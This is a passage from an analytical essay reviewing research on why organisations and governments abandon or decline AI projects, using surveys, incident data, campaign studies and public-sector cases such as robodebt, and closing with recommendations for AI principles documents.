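A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. The paper's text and its summary table disagree on four of the six counts for the incident database, though three of the gaps are small. The text mentions 23 cases of poor model performance, the same number the table gives for all development trouble, so the table may leave out other kinds. The paper doesn't explain the gap between 3 and 10 for organisational dynamics, and neither figure can support much of an argument.

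The summary table also has a single survey column for all 17 projects, which mixes those that people abandoned with those that they didn't. Separating them, using the paper's list of individual cases, leaves the main finding intact. Development trouble affected 11 of the 12 abandoned projects, while ethical concerns affected 3. (An appendix gives different reasons for one of the 12, but this hardly changes the totals.)

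The two sources differ so much because of how cases get into them. People report an incident when a system has hurt or alarmed somebody, so nearly every entry involves an ethical concern and most involve a system already in use. The people who report incidents also can't see budgets or office politics. The survey has the opposite bias because respondents described their own workplaces. They knew about missing data and lost sponsors but might never have heard an outsider's objection. The survey also covers twelve projects from volunteers, too few to give reliable percentages.

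The categories overlap in practice. One respondent's team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations on fishing vessels. It had no reliable record of which vessels were offending, so it would have had to rely on news reports or substitute a list of illegal fishing. The team also worried about discrimination and privacy. It stopped very early, while it was still defining the problem. The missing data was both a technical and a moral problem, because a poor substitute could have led to accusations against innocent crews.

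Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI project. One said their organisation needed "a centralized AI strategy". Another had warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might produce details that were not in them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most toolkits for responsible AI would not have helped either respondent, because those toolkits start after the decision to build.

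### Campaigns to end an algorithm

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 public campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with at least one owner abandoning the system. They found six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

1. Discovery: people learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics collect evidence, for instance by testing the algorithm or requesting public records.
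3. Dissemination: they publicise what they found.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers them, sometimes by denying the harm.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone.
6. Death: the owner stops using the algorithm and has to deal with its past decisions.

Publicity could matter more than evidence that had been available for years. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it. Two weeks later, the department decided to halt the pilot.

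Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Forcing an owner to abandon one took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Legislatures acted faster than courts, but every relevant law that Johnson and colleagues found banned only the use of a technology and left companies free to develop it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act mostly does the same.

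The 40 cases can't show how often campaigns succeed. The researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to build a timeline, and they defined abandonment as a response to harm or potential harm, which excludes projects that simply ran out of money. They also suspect some owners had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) looked only at governments and counted a wider range of reasons. It identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason, in 31 cases, was officials' doubt about whether the system was effective. Criticism or protest by civil society groups played a part in 26 cases, critical journalism in 24, legal action in 19, and officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias in only 13.

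Governments cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on face recognition. Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces under these bans may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers. Excluding the bans and moratoriums, 72% of the cancellations came after the system was in use.

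The pre-emptive bans are still the best evidence in these studies that public bodies sometimes refuse a technology before adopting it. City councils passed several of them after years of campaigning. But the concerns behind the bans included bias and inaccuracy, which better software could reduce.

Stopping an AI system late can harm the public. Australia's "robodebt" system sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay welfare benefits, and ran for nearly four years despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The German state of Baden-Württemberg handled a predictive policing system better. It ran a trial, involved a data protection officer from the start, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to continue. This process resembles a decision gate, though the trial lasted four years.

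### Who decides inside an agency

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, who also developed the Situate AI Guidebook, interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies about how they decide whether to adopt AI. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that one agency built a tool to score risk in child maltreatment cases but never deployed it, because a director objected. The director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once been the subject of a call to child services, and assumed that the algorithm would not have helped. The manager who told the story thought the director was mistaken, because the algorithm would have rated the family as very low risk.

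The manager may well have been right about the score. But the director could also have had a sound objection to scoring families at all, which a low score wouldn't resolve. Either way, another director might have approved the same tool, since interviewees said that the agency's leaders had taken very different views of AI over the years.

People with less power had less success. One agency researcher had repeatedly complained that the agency's AI tools served its own targets rather than the people it was meant to help, and said colleagues were tired of hearing it. Frontline staff typically saw a tool only when it was ready for a pilot. Many managers thought these workers distrusted AI because they didn't understand it, and tried to "convince" them. The workers had more specific worries, such as the extra hours they would spend entering data for the model.

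Many public bodies don't build their own AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, five of which could not develop their own AI. Such a city decides whether to buy a system that already exists. The purchasing department is an obvious place for a decision gate, since it can refuse to pay, but many of its checks apply only above a certain price. Employees can therefore start using free or very cheap AI without those checks, however much harm it could do.

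### Why nobody knows how often projects stop

The incident database includes 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of its entries. Those entries are publicised incidents, so the figure is almost no use for estimating the share of AI projects that organisations drop.

Suppose a company considers 100 AI projects in a year. Managers reject 60 as proposals and 25 as prototypes. The company deploys the other 15 and withdraws 3 of them after complaints. It has stopped 88 projects, 85 of them before deployment, but newspapers report only the 3 withdrawals. A researcher who relied on press reports alone would conclude that the company stops projects only after people complain about them.

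Companies rarely publish the proposals they reject. These proposals get little money or paperwork, and the people involved move on. When Chappidi and Singh asked practitioners about abandoned projects, the practitioners preferred to describe ones that had continued. Redden and colleagues had trouble finding out which systems governments were running, "let alone where the decisions not to pursue these systems are being made".

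Business surveys give larger numbers. A Deloitte poll of more than 3,000 executives found that only about a quarter of companies' AI pilots reach production (The News International, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds*, 2026). *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. These figures fit the practitioners' accounts, but they don't measure refusals. A firm that dropped one project out of fifty would count towards "over half", and a pilot can fail to reach production without anyone deciding to end it.

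*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes an AI project in a large public school system that slowed down although nobody had refused it. Developers built a tool that estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, to identify those who may need a referral. They had an early model within two months. Getting approval and access to collect data at more schools took over six months longer, and the tool has reached only about a dozen schools. Legara and colleagues propose that institutions choose between stopping a project, running only a pilot, and deploying more widely. At least some projects that would otherwise be left undecided would then get a decision that someone could record.

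### What this means for principles documents

Organisations do turn down AI projects, but the known reasons are mostly cost, technical failure or public harm. Neither Chappidi and Singh's six categories of reasons nor the list that Redden and colleagues used includes an organisation's own principles. This is only weak evidence that principles played no part, since an official's objection to a biased tool would be counted under ethical concerns even if it cited a fairness principle. Still, both studies reported plenty about the role of budgets, journalists and judges, and Google employees ended the company's work on Project Maven when they had no AI principles to cite.

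Drafters of principles documents could make better use of the ordinary reasons projects are stopped by requiring every team to show, before it receives money, that it can measure what it wants to predict, that it can get the data and that somebody will pay for maintenance. Three of the abandoned projects in the survey got as far as evaluating a model, and in one of them the team realised only then that its method wasn't scientifically rigorous. Asking these questions earlier might have avoided that work. Chappidi and Singh also suggest making teams spell out costs, including those of lawsuits and protests, because managers who aren't moved by an ethical risk may respond to a financial one.

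This would stop some harmful projects for the wrong reason, which is better than not stopping them. But it would not stop a harmful project that is cheap and works well.

### Systems that come back

Practical reasons for stopping a project can also be temporary. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project, for example once they had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Others had stopped building because buying a similar tool was cheaper or easier, so the organisation could still end up using one.

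Public systems also return after being stopped. Malta stopped its "Safe City" video surveillance programme but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. A supplier that loses one contract can sell the same software elsewhere. This is another reason to treat counts of abandoned systems with caution, since some could resume with a new budget or buyer.

Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would resume an abandoned project. A council that rejected street cameras because of false alarms could record the error rate it would accept. If it rejected them because it didn't want the police to follow people around town, it would have to record that no error rate would be acceptable.
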